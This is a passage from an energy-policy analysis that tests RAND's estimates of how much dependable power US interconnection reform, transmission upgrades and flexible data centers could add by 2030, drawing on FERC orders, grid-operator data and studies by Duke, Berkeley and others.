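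A battery is worth about five times as much at a solar farm as at the gas plant, because solar panels leave the grid connection free in the evening. Over a year, the solar farm at the gas plant supplies enough energy to run 125 MW of data center computers around the clock, but it can be counted on for only 14 MW at the peak.

With generator replacement, by contrast, the gas plant closes and a new plant takes over its connection. If the new plant is equally reliable, the region keeps 400 MW of dependable capacity that it would otherwise have lost. RAND's estimate of 82 GW already subtracts closures, so a replacement adds to the total even though the region has no more capacity than it had before the closure.

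### Where could 65 to 130 GW come from?

RAND calls interconnection one of the most important near-term bottlenecks. It lists manual studies, high upgrade costs and inconsistent rules for surplus interconnection as barriers. It recommends wider use of surplus interconnection, standard rules for replacing generators, and more information about which connections have spare capacity. RAND doesn't explain in its summary how it calculated the 65 to 130 GW, and it doesn't divide that figure among these remedies, so the best available test is to estimate how much each could plausibly add.

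Most estimates of surplus interconnection made independently of RAND come from one group at UC Berkeley, so they are not independent of one another. GridLab's *Surplus Interconnection* (2025) cites the group's estimate that existing sites across the country could take more than 850 GW of new generation. Utility Dive reports that the group found room for 76 GW in California alone, nearly as much as the 89 GW the state had in 2024.

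These totals are nameplate capacity, and the Berkeley work on PJM shows that the dependable part is much smaller. Utility Dive reports that PJM's underused thermal plants could share their connections with 74 GW of solar and 5 GW of wind by 2030. Adding 23 GW of six-hour batteries at existing renewable sites would make room for another 53 GW of solar and wind. Together, these additions total 155 GW. *PJM Infographic*, a fact sheet that appears to use the same estimate, calculates that they would supply 288 TWh a year, or 108 percent of the growth PJM expects in energy use by 2030. They would add only 13.6 GW of firm capacity at the peak, or 46 percent of the expected growth in peak demand.

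In PJM, about 9 percent of the surplus potential is dependable. Most of that probably comes from batteries, as the worked example suggests. If the same share applied nationally, about 75 GW of the 850 GW would be dependable.

Generator replacement could add at most about 44 GW, the dependable capacity inferred earlier for all the plant closures in RAND's estimate. Reaching that figure would require replacing every closing plant with an equally dependable one by 2030. RAND has also suggested delaying half of those closures, which would leave fewer grid connections for new plants to take over. Faster studies could add the 26 GW that RAND associated in 2025 with a five-percentage-point rise in completion rates.

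Together these come to about 145 GW. RAND's low estimate of 65 GW is 45 percent of that, and its high estimate of 130 GW is 90 percent. The total could be higher if developers chose more batteries and fewer solar panels than the Berkeley researchers assumed. But reaching 130 GW would mean that utilities and developers used almost every suitable site in the country within a few years, and GridLab reports that use of surplus connections is far below the potential.

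Some obstacles are contractual. Two companies that share a connection have to agree on who may use it and when, and *PJM Infographic* recommends a standard contract to make this easier. It also warns of a "one-year cliff", meaning that after the older plant retires, the newer one can keep the connection for only a year unless it obtains its own rights. A bank may therefore hesitate to lend for a 20-year battery.

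The rules have improved since RAND made its first estimates. In 2025 FERC accepted PJM's new rules on surplus interconnection, and in 2026 it accepted PJM's rules for transferring a closing plant's interconnection rights, according to PJM's *Informational Report on Stakeholder Processes Addressing Resource Adequacy for New Large Loads* (2026).

### Repairing the queue itself

FERC's main reform, Order 2023, was meant to deter speculative applications. Developers must now show control of a site, put down larger deposits, and pay penalties if they withdraw, with higher penalties as the studies advance. Operators must study projects in groups instead of one at a time, publish maps of available capacity, and pay penalties if they finish studies late. The Foundation for American Innovation has urged FERC to enforce those penalties without exception.

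There are signs that the order is working. Developers are giving up on weak projects sooner, which disrupts fewer studies. The median withdrawal came after 21 months in the first half of 2026, down from 35 months in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026). The grid operators in California, Texas and the central states also signed agreements for record amounts of capacity in 2025.

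Progress is uneven, though. In July 2026, three years after the order, PJM, MISO and New York's operator still lacked final approval for all their new rules. On November 20, FERC approved MISO's plan to speed up studies of its old queue of about 125 GW, which would otherwise have faced further delays (Howland 2026, *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process*).

Stricter entry rules reduce the number of withdrawals, but the remaining withdrawals still change other developers' costs. SPP has a more thorough solution, approved by FERC in March 2026, in which it will plan new lines in advance for the plants it expects and charge developers a standard fee per megawatt. Each developer in the four-plant example would know its bill from the start, and the bill wouldn't rise if another developer withdrew. One industry group objects that the fee is higher than SPP's past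 connection costs, but a developer may find a high, certain cost easier to finance than one that could double.

Operators could also study batteries more realistically. MISO assumes in its studies that a battery charges at its maximum rate, and PJM makes owners either accept a study that assumes charging even at the peak or promise to charge only off-peak. In practice, an owner has little reason to buy electricity when it is most expensive. ACORE argues that such assumptions lead operators to demand upgrades the grid doesn't need. If so, the assumptions hold back the battery projects that would make surplus interconnection useful at the peak.

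Automation should shorten the studies. PJM is working with Google and Tapestry, a grid software project from Google's parent company, on AI tools for reviewing applications. Faster software would help most with restudies, since an operator could update everyone's costs soon after a withdrawal. But it wouldn't speed up construction of the grid upgrades, and part of the five-year wait comes after the studies end. Projects that signed agreements in 2025 had typically applied well over three years earlier.

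### Fast tracks, and who loses by them

Three grid operators now let selected projects skip ahead in the connection queue. The table combines figures from ACORE, the energy data company Modo Energy, and T&D World's *MISO Launches Fifth ERAS Cycle to Fast Track New Power Generation*.

| Fast track | Accepted for study | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| PJM, one-time round in 2025 | 51 projects, 11.8 GW | 10 projects with almost 4 GW dropped out |
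| PJM, expedited track | Up to 10 projects a year | FERC approved it in June 2026; it ends in 2027 |
| MISO, before the fifth round | 47 projects, nearly 28 GW | 25 projects with about 11 GW have completed agreements |
| MISO, fifth round | 15 projects, about 7.3 GW | Studies began in September 2026 |
| SPP, one-time round | 13 GW | Under study |

After the PJM withdrawals, about 56 GW of nameplate capacity remains. Roughly 70 percent is gas, so planners would probably credit the whole group with around 40 GW. This resembles RAND's proposal to connect highly accredited projects first, which it estimated could add up to 64 GW. But not all of the 40 GW is additional, because developers would have built some of these plants anyway, and RAND may already count a few of them in its 82 GW.

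More projects will also drop out. PJM's round lost a third of its capacity within about a year, mainly because of connection costs. Nine of the ten projects that left faced bills of about $90 million or more, with some as high as $1.3 billion. A faster study tells developers about these costs sooner but doesn't lower them.

ACORE's main objection is fairness. PJM added its chosen projects to a group that had been waiting since 2020 or 2021, without protecting the older projects from cost increases. The added projects can use up spare room on the lines and leave others to pay for the next upgrade. The selection rules also favor certain owners and technologies. PJM gave over half of its points for a project's capacity, which puts wind and solar at a disadvantage. In MISO, all 45 projects in the first four rounds used places reserved for utilities and others that serve customers directly, according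 to Modo Energy's *MISO ERAS Cycle 5*. Independent companies took 10 of the 15 places in the fifth round.

FERC replies that the need is urgent and the exceptions are small. In approving PJM's expedited track, it found that the entry rules "are tailored to addressing near-term resource adequacy needs", and it stressed that the track is temporary and open to only a few projects. Bloomberg Law's *MISO Approved to Expedite Power-Plant Review on Central US Grid* (2025) explains that FERC had earlier rejected a version of MISO's plan, and approved it only after MISO limited it to 68 projects. The environmental group Clean Wisconsin and others have challenged the MISO approval in a federal appeals court, according to FERC.

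The reply is convincing for plants that can open soon, and PJM's expedited track requires operation within three years. It is weaker for much of the gas capacity in the other rounds. PJM expects a new gas turbine plant to take at least four years under optimistic assumptions, so one that gets its agreement in late 2026 would open in late 2030 at the earliest. Developers can build solar farms and batteries in about two years. If the goal is dependable capacity by 2030, the case for expediting batteries is stronger than the case for expediting a gas plant without turbines on order.

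### Connecting the customers

The queues for connecting data centers have many of the same problems. Some analysts cited in *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) say there may be as many as ten requests for every data center that companies eventually build. That is partly because developers apply to several utilities at once when they don't know which will be quickest.

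The Department of Energy wanted FERC to set one national rule for these customers. Instead, in June 2026 FERC told the regional operators to write their own policies (Goldberg, *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies*, 2026). FERC's order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), broadly defines a large load as a new customer with peak demand of at least 50 MW that connects to a high-voltage line. FERC gave PJM 60 days to defend its existing rules or propose better ones. Any new rules would have to cover how these customers apply, who pays for upgrades, and what service is available to those willing to limit their power use.

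PJM also planned to cut off large customers first in a shortage if they hadn't brought matching new generation. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9 because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory. PJM and other operators filed new proposals on November 16, five of which Patel (2026) describes in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*.

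Faster connections for data centers mostly add demand, but PJM's new proposal could also help add supply. It would study large customers and new plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. A power plant next to a data center sends less power over distant lines, so the pair may need fewer upgrades than either would alone. If FERC approves the plan in early 2027 and the first review starts at once, developers would have results in early 2028. That would leave enough time to build solar farms and batteries by 2030, but not a new gas plant.

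## How much more can existing transmission lines carry?

Many existing lines could carry 10 to 40 percent more power in favorable weather, but RAND estimates that using the lines better would add only 0 to "7+" GW by 2030. The estimate is low because lines only carry power, so extra capacity helps when demand peaks only if plants at one end have power to spare while customers at the other end are short.

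### What limits a line

Heat usually limits how much power shorter lines can carry. Current warms the wire, which expands and sags toward the ground. According to PJM, a line that sags too far can short out against objects below it, and overheating can permanently weaken the metal.

Long lines usually reach other limits first. Voltage falls along a heavily loaded line and can drop too low at the far end for equipment to work properly. Generators at the two ends also have to turn in step, and a sudden fault can more easily knock them out of step when the line is heavily loaded. Measuring the wire's temperature doesn't raise either limit.

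Operators also have to leave room for failures. Suppose two identical lines supply a city, and each can carry 1,000 MW. If one fails, its power shifts to the other almost instantly, so the operator keeps the total near 1,000 MW and each line runs half empty. (Lines can tolerate a brief overload, so real limits are somewhat higher.)

Stanford researchers calculated that western utilities used only 18 to 52 percent of their line capacity during the 90 hours of highest demand, according to Ross (2026), in *Looking Beyond Worst-Case Scenarios*. Much of the unused capacity is there in case another line fails.

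### Why new lines will mostly miss 2030

Berlin and Willey (2026), in *Expanding transmission infrastructure to achieve low-cost, reliable, and abundant energy*, report that permits and construction for a new line take six and a half years on average, less than the 10 to 12 years mentioned earlier. Even at that pace, a line proposed in January 2027 would open in mid-2033. They also cite a Department of Energy study of more than 30 projects in which permits alone took about ten years.

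Construction of new high-voltage lines has also slowed, from an average of 1,700 miles a year between 2010 and 2014 to 350 miles a year between 2020 and 2023. Lines already under construction can still open by 2030, and utilities can replace the wires on existing towers in two or three years if they can get the equipment.

### How the three technologies work

Grid-enhancing technologies are equipment and software that let existing lines carry more power. RAND names three: dynamic line ratings, topology optimization and power flow control.

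Dynamic line ratings adjust a line's limit to the weather. At the wire's highest safe temperature, the heat it gains from current and sunshine equals the heat it loses to the air, so the maximum current is:

$$I_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{q_c + q_r - q_s}{R}}$$

Here $q_c$ is the heat that air and wind carry away from each meter of wire, $q_r$ is the heat the wire radiates, $q_s$ is the heat it absorbs from the sun, and $R$ is its electrical resistance per meter. The current a line can carry rises with the square root of net cooling, so 44 percent more net cooling allows 20 percent more current.

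A traditional static rating assumes hot weather and little wind all season. An ambient-adjusted rating changes with the air temperature, usually every hour. According to Tsuchida's 2026 paper for ACORE, *Ambient-Adjusted Ratings and Dynamic Line Ratings*, it typically adds 5 to 15 percent. A dynamic rating also accounts for wind, which cools the wire strongly, and often adds 10 to 40 percent.

Topology optimization and power flow control change the routes power takes. Electricity divides among all available paths according to how strongly each resists it, regardless of whether a path has spare capacity. Suppose a small line with a limit of 100 MW and a large line with a limit of 800 MW connect the same two places, and the small line naturally takes a fifth of the flow. The small line reaches its limit when the total flow is 500 MW, while the large line is carrying only half of its limit.

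Topology optimization uses software to find useful switching changes. In this example, the operator could disconnect the small line, which would let the large one carry 800 MW by itself. Disconnecting a line leaves fewer paths if another one fails, so the operator first has to check that the grid could keep running if that happened. With power flow control, a device on the small line would hold it at 100 MW while the large line carried 800 MW, for a total of 900 MW.

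### A line in Pennsylvania

PPL Electric, a Pennsylvania utility, had a congested line between Susquehanna and Harwood with a static rating of 730 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 730 MW. *Dynamic Line Rating* (Quier and Alexander, 2021) described options for PPL, which the table converts into megawatts.

| Option | Extra capacity | Time needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line ratings | 73–219 MW | Months | Less than $1 million |
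| New wires | 248 MW | 2–3 years | $0.5 million per mile |
| Double circuit | 774 MW | 3–5 years | $2–3 million per mile |

Even at the low end, dynamic ratings would cost less than $14 per kilowatt, compared with a median of $375 for grid upgrades in the SPP study described earlier. PPL could also install the sensors without shutting down the line, while both kinds of construction would need long outages.

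PPL eventually put dynamic ratings on three lines. According to Ross, Idaho National Laboratory found that normal ratings were 17 percent higher than temperature adjustments alone would have allowed. On a 730 MW line, that is about 124 MW. Tsuchida reports that congestion disappeared on the Susquehanna line in the two winter periods studied, and that higher ratings on the Juniata-Cumberland line cut congestion costs by nearly $60 million. That is far more than the $23.5 million a year that PPL had projected for the congested lines (Lehmann, Rosenberger and Elko, *Dynamic Line Ratings Operations Integration*, 2022).

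Dynamic ratings didn't remove the need for construction. In October 2022, PPL asked state regulators for permission to put new wires on about 14 miles of the Juniata line (Lent, 2022, *Letter of Notification of PPL Electric Utilities Corporation*).

A higher rating for the wire also doesn't always mean the line can carry more. On a line belonging to Great River Energy, a Minnesota power cooperative, the wire's summer capacity rose from 142 to 211 MW. But other equipment on the circuit could handle only 173 MW, so the usable gain was 31 MW instead of 69, according to T&D World's *One Year Later*.

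### Why RAND counts so little

RAND calls the gains from better use of transmission smaller and more uncertain than those from some other reforms. RAND doesn't explain in its summary how it calculated its estimate of 0 to 7+ GW, but there are good reasons for a low figure.

Suppose a heat wave leaves a region 1 GW short on an August evening, while its neighbor has 0.5 GW to spare. If better ratings let the line between them carry another 0.2 GW, the region gains 0.2 GW of dependable supply. The higher rating doesn't add any supply if the heat wave has also used up the neighbor's surplus.

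Hot, still weather also reduces how much a line can carry. Ross notes that ambient-adjusted ratings can fall below static ones in very hot weather. According to Tsuchida, dynamic ratings at Great River Energy raised one line's summer capacity by an average of 50.5 percent, but they fell below the old seasonal limit for 2 to 3 percent of the summer (roughly 44 to 66 hours). If those hours coincide with peak demand, planners can't count on any extra capacity from the line when they most need it.

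The low ratings don't increase RAND's total, but they are still useful because they show operators that a line is less safe than they thought.

Gaining the 7 GW doesn't look technically difficult. It equals the expected gain on 32 to 96 lines like PPL's, and sensors at less than $1 million per line would cost under $100 million in total. Spare generation behind those lines at the peak is harder to find. The plus sign may cover benefits that RAND didn't quantify, such as faster connections for new plants, although those could overlap with the gains from interconnection reform.

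### Studies that report larger benefits

Larger figures for these technologies usually measure something else. The software company OATI says its program could unlock up to 20 percent more "bulk capacity" (Martucci 2026, *Software-based initiative could unlock up to 20% more bulk capacity*). Twenty percent of peak US demand would be about 150 GW, but the program makes better use of existing lines and plants rather than building new ones. OATI is also seeking federal money for the program.

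Ampacimon, which sells line-rating technology, estimates that ambient-adjusted ratings add 15 to 40 percent to a line's capacity, according to Utility Dive. Tsuchida's estimate of 5 to 15 percent is a better guide, since 40 percent is closer to what dynamic ratings add when wind cools the lines. Tsuchida's paper also had help from companies that sell dynamic ratings, including Ampacimon, so its examples probably favor successes.

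Reliability studies often measure transfer capacity, the amount of power that can move between areas. *FERC brushes off transmission study mandated by Congress* (Behr and Camacho, 2026) reports that NERC concluded 35 GW of additional line capacity would be "prudent" insurance against extreme weather. That capacity would let regions share surplus power, but the surplus on a given evening could be far less than 35 GW.

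Congestion added $12 billion to wholesale power costs in 2024, according to a draft Department of Energy study described in *What can best ease transmission bottlenecks?* (Howland, 2026). *The System Value of Grid-Enhancing Technologies under Alternative Transmission Deployment Strategies* (Knittel, Senga and Vuppanapalli, 2026) used a model of the US power system in 2035 and found that grid-enhancing technologies could save up to about $1.34 billion a year. Raising capacity by 30 percent on the 10 percent of lines that were most often congested saved only about $25 million.

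That is less than PPL reportedly saved on one line, but the two figures measure different costs. Part of what customers pay for congestion is extra profit for well-placed power plants, which isn't a cost to the system as a whole. A national model can also miss severe local bottlenecks. Neither figure contradicts RAND's, because a line that lets a cheap wind farm replace an expensive gas plant for most of the year saves money even if it adds nothing at the peak.

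### Why utilities hold back

Regulated utilities earn a return on the money they invest, so cheap improvements earn them little. PPL estimates that replacing the wires on 14 miles of the Juniata line would cost about $7 million. At an illustrative 10 percent return, the utility would earn about $700,000 in the first year. It would earn $100,000 on $1 million of sensors, even if the sensors saved customers $60 million. Senator Angus King argued at a July 2026 hearing that this system rewards overbuilding, according to Daily Energy Insider's *FERC Commissioners Defend Large-Load Interconnection Orders, Back Hydropower Licensing Streamlining* (2026).

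RAND proposes incentives, pilots and tariff reform. One possible incentive is to let utilities keep part of the savings. FERC held a workshop on this idea in 2021, and its chairman, Laura Swett, has set up a task force to consider incentives based on savings that utilities can demonstrate. A utility that kept 5 percent of $60 million in savings would earn $3 million, more than four times its return on the new wires. But someone would have to estimate what congestion would have cost without the sensors, and the utility would benefit from a high estimate.

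RAND also identifies operators' lack of data and experience as a barrier, which pilot projects help address. Great River Energy, a cooperative, put sensors on ten lines without hiring new staff, and can move the sensors to other lines later. The Department of Energy is also supporting 31 projects in 26 states with $1.9 billion for advanced cables, sensors and controls, according to Canary Media's *Advanced grid tech gets a $1.9B DOE boost*.

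Tariff reform, which changes the rules under which grid operators sell their services, has progressed furthest. FERC commissioner Rosner (2026) explains in *Open Letter to Technical Conference Participants* that in its June 2026 orders on large customers, FERC found that operators' tariffs may be unlawful if they ignore grid-enhancing technologies in studies of how to connect a data center. Utilities would also have to explain publicly why they declined to use these technologies. Swett believes FERC generally can't order utilities to build particular equipment, so a utility could still study a cheap option, reject it and publish its reasons.

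States can go further, and some have passed their own laws. Lefler (2026), in *US State Legislation on Advanced Transmission Technologies*, recommends that states carry out existing laws better and pass new ones.

### Line ratings in 2026

FERC's Order 881, issued in December 2021, requires ambient-adjusted ratings on most lines, with exceptions for those whose capacity is limited by voltage or stability. The original deadline was July 2025, but FERC has granted many extensions. On March 4, 2026, PJM became the first regional operator to comply, and it now updates ratings every hour using forecasts for 47 weather zones. According to Utility Dive, SPP planned to follow in September, and New England and California in December. MISO and New York have until the end of 2028.

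This rule could achieve much of what RAND wants without further reform. According to Tsuchida, the Texas utility Oncor estimated in a study that 5 percent more capacity would relieve up to 60 percent of congestion, and 10 percent more would relieve most of it. Dynamic ratings would then be most useful on lines that remain congested, especially in windy areas.

FERC has no equivalent requirement for dynamic ratings. In June 2024 it asked for comments on requiring line ratings to reflect sunshine and, on certain lines, wind, but it had made no final decision by July 2026. Order 881 will have taken seven years to take effect in MISO and New York. Even if FERC required dynamic ratings in 2027 and operators adopted them twice as fast, the last operators would start using them in the second half of 2030.

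## Could backup generators and flexible data centers free up capacity?

Data centers that can disconnect from the grid or cut their power use for a few dozen hours a year could free up tens of gigawatts by 2030. RAND estimates 11 to 106 GW from supplemental generation, which covers backup and on-site generators. The low end looks achievable with methods companies have already tested, but the high end would require nearly every data center in the country to take part.

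### What firm load costs

RAND's 82 GW estimate treats data centers as firm load, which must be supplied even when demand peaks. This rules out a lot of capacity, because the highest peaks last only a few hours a year. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, looked at 22 areas that together account for 95 percent of the country's peak demand. Between 2016 and 2024, average demand in these areas was typically 53 percent of the highest peak.

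With a 15 percent reserve margin, each gigawatt of demand that can leave the grid at the peak reduces the dependable supply needed by 1.15 GW. Under Berkeley Lab's main forecast, 82 GW is about 50 GW less than the country needs. If half of the 64 GW of new data center demand could leave the grid at the peak, the shortfall would shrink to about 13 GW. If all of it could, there would be a surplus of about 23 GW. Some of this gain may already be counted in the 82 GW, which includes on-site generators.

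### Why the range is so wide

According to RAND, data centers often have backup generators, but rules and market incentives limit how much these can help in an emergency. RAND proposes changing the rules, supporting cleaner alternatives to diesel, and rewriting tariffs so that large customers benefit from switching to on-site or neighboring generation when power is short. It says the result depends on "implementation and participation", which is consistent with its high estimate being almost ten times its low one.

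If every US data center left the grid at once in 2030, that would free up about 104 GW, a rough ceiling for judging how much participation the high end needs. A generator that can't send power to the grid relieves it only of what the data center would have drawn. Berkeley Lab forecasts that all US data centers will draw an average of 74 GW in 2030, which implies a peak of about 90 GW at a load factor of 82 percent. The 104 GW is that peak plus the reserve behind it.

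That is very close to RAND's 106 GW. The match may be a coincidence, since RAND's estimate is older than the forecast and could include generators at hospitals or factories. On the same basis, reaching the low estimate of 11 GW would require data centers that account for about a tenth of total data center demand to take part.

Counting generators is a less reliable way to estimate how much capacity they could free up. In December 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of 35 GW of idle backup generators at hospitals, offices and data centers, according to The Laconia Daily Sun. But by the end of that year, Virginia alone had permitted more than 10,500 data center generators with a combined capacity of 27 GW, according to the Breathe Project, a clean-air group. That is more than half of the 47 GW of data center capacity then installed nationwide. Many of the permits probably cover spare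 generators or unfinished buildings, neither of which can relieve the grid.

### What keeps the generators idle

Most backup generators burn diesel, and federal air rules treat them as emergency equipment. Cummins, which makes generators, says the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets them run up to 50 hours a year if a local authority calls on them to prevent local power interruptions. State and local rules add more limits, according to EPRI's *DCFlex Deliverables*.

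Owners can buy cleaner diesel generators that meet the Tier 4 emissions standard. But these have to shut down if their emissions controls malfunction, so a fault in the exhaust system could cut off backup power during a blackout. Cummins says data centers found that risk unacceptable, though interest in the generators has revived as some programs for cutting demand become mandatory.

Market terms discourage owners too. Suppose, using made-up prices, that a 100 MW data center pays $80 per megawatt-hour for grid power and $300 to generate its own from diesel. Running on diesel for 20 hours costs it an extra $440,000. Under an ordinary tariff it gets little in return, even if it has saved the region from building 115 MW of new capacity. A tariff that shared some of that saving with the data center could easily cover the fuel.

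The government can also override the usual limits. In July 2026 the Department of Energy authorized PJM to deploy data centers' diesel generators (Prior, *Energy Secretary Authorizes Diesel Generator Use*, 2026) to leave more power for air conditioning during a heat wave (Hale, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, 2026). The department announced another emergency order on July 14 (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Period of Hot Weather*, 2026). Planners can't rely on such orders, just as they can't rely on the orders that keep old plants open.

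### How Duke found 76 to 126 GW

Norris and colleagues asked how much new demand each area could take if the new customers cut back whenever total demand would otherwise exceed its past record. They used nine years of hourly data and separate records for summer and winter. For a constant new load $L$, the share of its energy that customers would have to give up in a year is:

$$c(L) = \frac{\sum_t \max(0,\; D_t + L - P_t)}{8{,}760\,L}$$

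Here $D_t$ is existing demand in hour $t$ and $P_t$ is the record for that season. The researchers averaged this share over the nine years and found the load that brought the average to a chosen limit.

Suppose a region with a record peak of 10 GW adds a 1 GW data center. When everyone else uses 8.9 GW, the data center can run at full power. When they use 9.6 GW, it has to cut its grid use by 0.6 GW. If they reach 10 GW again, it has to stop drawing power from the grid.

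The table gives the national results. The last column converts the lost energy into hours at zero grid power.

| Energy given up | New load the grid could take | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut | Equivalent hours fully off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours | 22 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours | 44 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours | 88 |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours | 438 |

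Most cuts are partial. In 88 percent of the affected hours, the new customers could keep at least half of their grid power.

The 50-hour limit on diesel generators is less restrictive than it seems if data centers take turns running them. Each generator would then run for about 44 hours to support 98 GW of new load. At the record peak, however, every generator would have to run at once. The rule's reference to local interruptions could also exclude many regional shortages. Enchanted Rock's *Beyond backup* contrasts the limit with the 350 to 3,000 hours a year when utilities may need help at the peak, a comparison that suits the company's business of selling gas-fueled backup.

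PJM could take 18 GW of new load at the 0.5 percent limit and nearly 24 GW at 1 percent. It expects about 24 GW of new data centers by 2030, so in theory all of them would fit at the 1 percent limit. At 0.5 percent, MISO could take 15 GW, and ERCOT and SPP about 10 GW each.

The main weakness is that Norris and colleagues don't model transmission. Even if a region's total demand stays within its record peak, a data center could overload the line that serves it. They also ignore how long power plants take to start and average mild and severe years together. With more solar power on the grid, shortages increasingly come after sunset instead of at peak demand, so a method based on past peaks can miss them.

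Two further problems affect a comparison with RAND. Homes and factories will use some of the same spare capacity, and that capacity will shrink if old plants close without replacement. But the researchers don't count the reserve that planners hold above the record peak, which makes their estimate more cautious.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* goes further than the evidence allows. It describes roughly 100 GW of data centers connecting "with no new power supply or delivery infrastructure upgrades". The Duke researchers warn against that conclusion because they didn't test whether power lines could carry the added load. The article's author, Varun Sivaram, runs Emerald AI, which sells software for making data centers flexible.

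### Six sites in PJM

*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) did model the lines, but only in one utility's territory. The researchers came from Princeton University and two software companies, Camus and encoord. They modeled a 500 MW data center at each of six real sites, one at a time, and simulated every hour of a year. Google paid for the study and reviewed it before publication, and Camus and encoord both sell software for planning this kind of connection.

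Two of the six sites could take the full load at all times. At the other four, limits on the power lines prevented this for a few hours a year.

| Site | Power always available | Hours a year over the limit | Largest cut needed | Longest cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 326 MW | 7 | 109 MW | 4 hours |
| Whale | 322 MW | 11 | 113 MW | 4 hours |
| Pony | 314 MW | 13 | 121 MW | 5 hours |
| Hare | 154 MW | 35 | 281 MW | 16 hours |
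| Shark and Snake | 500 MW | 0 | None | None |

All six would also have to cut back for about 32 hours a year when the region is short of generation. Even Hare could therefore use the grid for more than 99 percent of the year. With dynamic line ratings, Hare's 35 hours of cuts fell to three, and Koala needed none even at 700 MW.

The researchers conclude that flexible data centers could reach full power three to five years sooner by avoiding major line upgrades. This result follows largely from their assumption that the upgrades take five to seven years, while a data center and its basic connection take two. The simulations show that a data center could manage without the upgrades, but they don't estimate how long a utility would take to approve the arrangement.

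A flexible data center also needs a lot of equipment. Besides batteries and small generators for the hours when the lines are full, it has to arrange dependable capacity for the power it always takes from the grid. At Koala, this means contracts for 2,000 MW of solar, 50 MW of wind and a group of home batteries and other small devices, plus 202 MW of gas generators on site. The solar farms are accredited at about 6 percent, so they count for only 118 MW of dependable capacity. Supplying all 24 GW of PJM's expected data centers this way would take 96 GW of solar, and developers finish only a small share of the projects they propose.

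Flexible data centers reduce how much capacity the region has to build, but by less than the Duke results might suggest. In Brancucci and colleagues' model, each gigawatt of new data centers normally requires 2.17 GW of new nameplate capacity. If a fifth of the data centers' demand is flexible, the requirement falls by 0.27 GW, or about 13 percent.

### Data centers that have cut their power

Field tests suggest that data centers can make small cuts in their power use. Norris and colleagues cite a 2012 Berkeley Lab study in which data centers typically reduced demand by 10 percent within 6 to 15 minutes. Google has postponed less urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska and the Southeast, as well as in Europe and Taiwan.

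In a 2025 test in Phoenix, Emerald AI cut the power use of a 256-chip cluster by 25 percent for three hours while keeping service at an acceptable level. The cluster was a tiny fraction of the size of a modern data center, and the company was testing its own product. But if all US data centers could do the same in 2030, they would draw about 23 GW less from the grid at the peak, twice RAND's low estimate, without burning any diesel.

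Bitcoin miners have made much deeper cuts. One company in Texas has at times reduced its demand by 95 percent, and in one month it earned more from helping the grid than from mining. But miners have no customers waiting for an answer, so their cuts are weak evidence of what AI services could do.

None of these tests, with AI or ordinary computing, comes close to the complete cuts that Duke's method requires at a record peak. During those hours, data centers would have to use on-site power or move work to another region. They would also have to reduce demand gradually to avoid a sudden surplus of power like the one in Virginia in July 2024.

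### Rules in Texas and Washington

Texas Senate Bill 6, enacted in June 2025, requires flexibility from new customers that need at least 75 MW. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets utilities cut their power during rotating blackouts. In an emergency, ERCOT can also tell data centers with substantial backup generation to use it or reduce demand. The law separately calls for a voluntary program that pays large customers to cut back before an expected shortage.

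The voluntary program could do more for capacity than the mandatory cuts. Planners try to build enough supply that blackouts almost never happen, so they can't count the mandatory cuts, which come only during a blackout, as a substitute for a power plant. Those cuts mainly protect homes and hospitals. In response to the changing rules, some companies are considering 50 to 100 hours of on-site backup, according to e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers’ Use of Diesel Generators for Backup Power Is Commonplace*.

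Senate Bill 6 also requires state approval before a large new customer can take power directly from an existing plant. Such a deal can help the customer connect sooner, but it adds no supply, because the plant already serves other customers. FERC faced the same problem in November 2024, when it rejected an agreement to send more power from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to an Amazon data center next door.

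In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to write clearer rules for customers located beside power plants, including services for those that agree to limit how much power they draw from the grid. FERC raised the same issue for other regions in its June 2026 orders on large customers. SPP has proposed letting data centers connect without guaranteed service if they can rely on their own generation when the grid is full, according to Enchanted Rock. Utilities are increasingly asking the largest data center companies to supply their own power, the University of Houston reports.

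In July 2026, EPA (2026) announced that its Acid Rain Program doesn't apply to power plants with no connection to the public grid. This makes it easier for a data center to run entirely on its own power, which keeps its demand off the grid. But RAND wants supplemental generation to help others in an emergency, and a plant with no grid connection can't do that.

### Uptime and idle chips

Data center companies often sign contracts that promise customers nearly uninterrupted service, and they pay penalties when they don't deliver it. In buildings with many tenants, the operator may not control the computers. The service contracts are the main reason that data centers have rarely joined programs for cutting electricity demand, even though such programs had 33 GW enrolled in wholesale markets in 2023.

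AI companies can pause model training for two hours, but people using a chatbot expect an immediate reply. EPRI attributes 30 to 40 percent of AI's energy use to training and about 60 percent to answering users, according to Norris and colleagues. Energy Innovation's *Dodging the Firm Fixation for Data Centers and the Grid* argues that AI demand varies much more than the flat profile utilities assume. Batteries and generators can keep the computers running for work that can't wait.

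The cost of idle chips is a weaker objection. Brancucci and colleagues assume that each megawatt earns $8 million a year. At that rate, a data center that gave up 0.5 percent of its annual energy use by switching off would lose about $40,000 per megawatt each year, while waiting three years for a connection would cost it $24 million per megawatt in revenue.

Keeping the computers running costs more, but the extra earnings can exceed the cost. The researchers estimate that their approach would add $1.2 billion to $1.4 billion to the lifetime cost of a 500 MW site, while opening three years early would bring in an extra $2.3 billion to $3.2 billion in operating earnings. Sites that open at least two years early generally gain more than they spend. A fall in AI revenue would reduce that gain. A data center that already has a firm connection has no delay to avoid, so it would need a payment or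 a cheaper tariff as a reason to take part.

### Diesel and fuel

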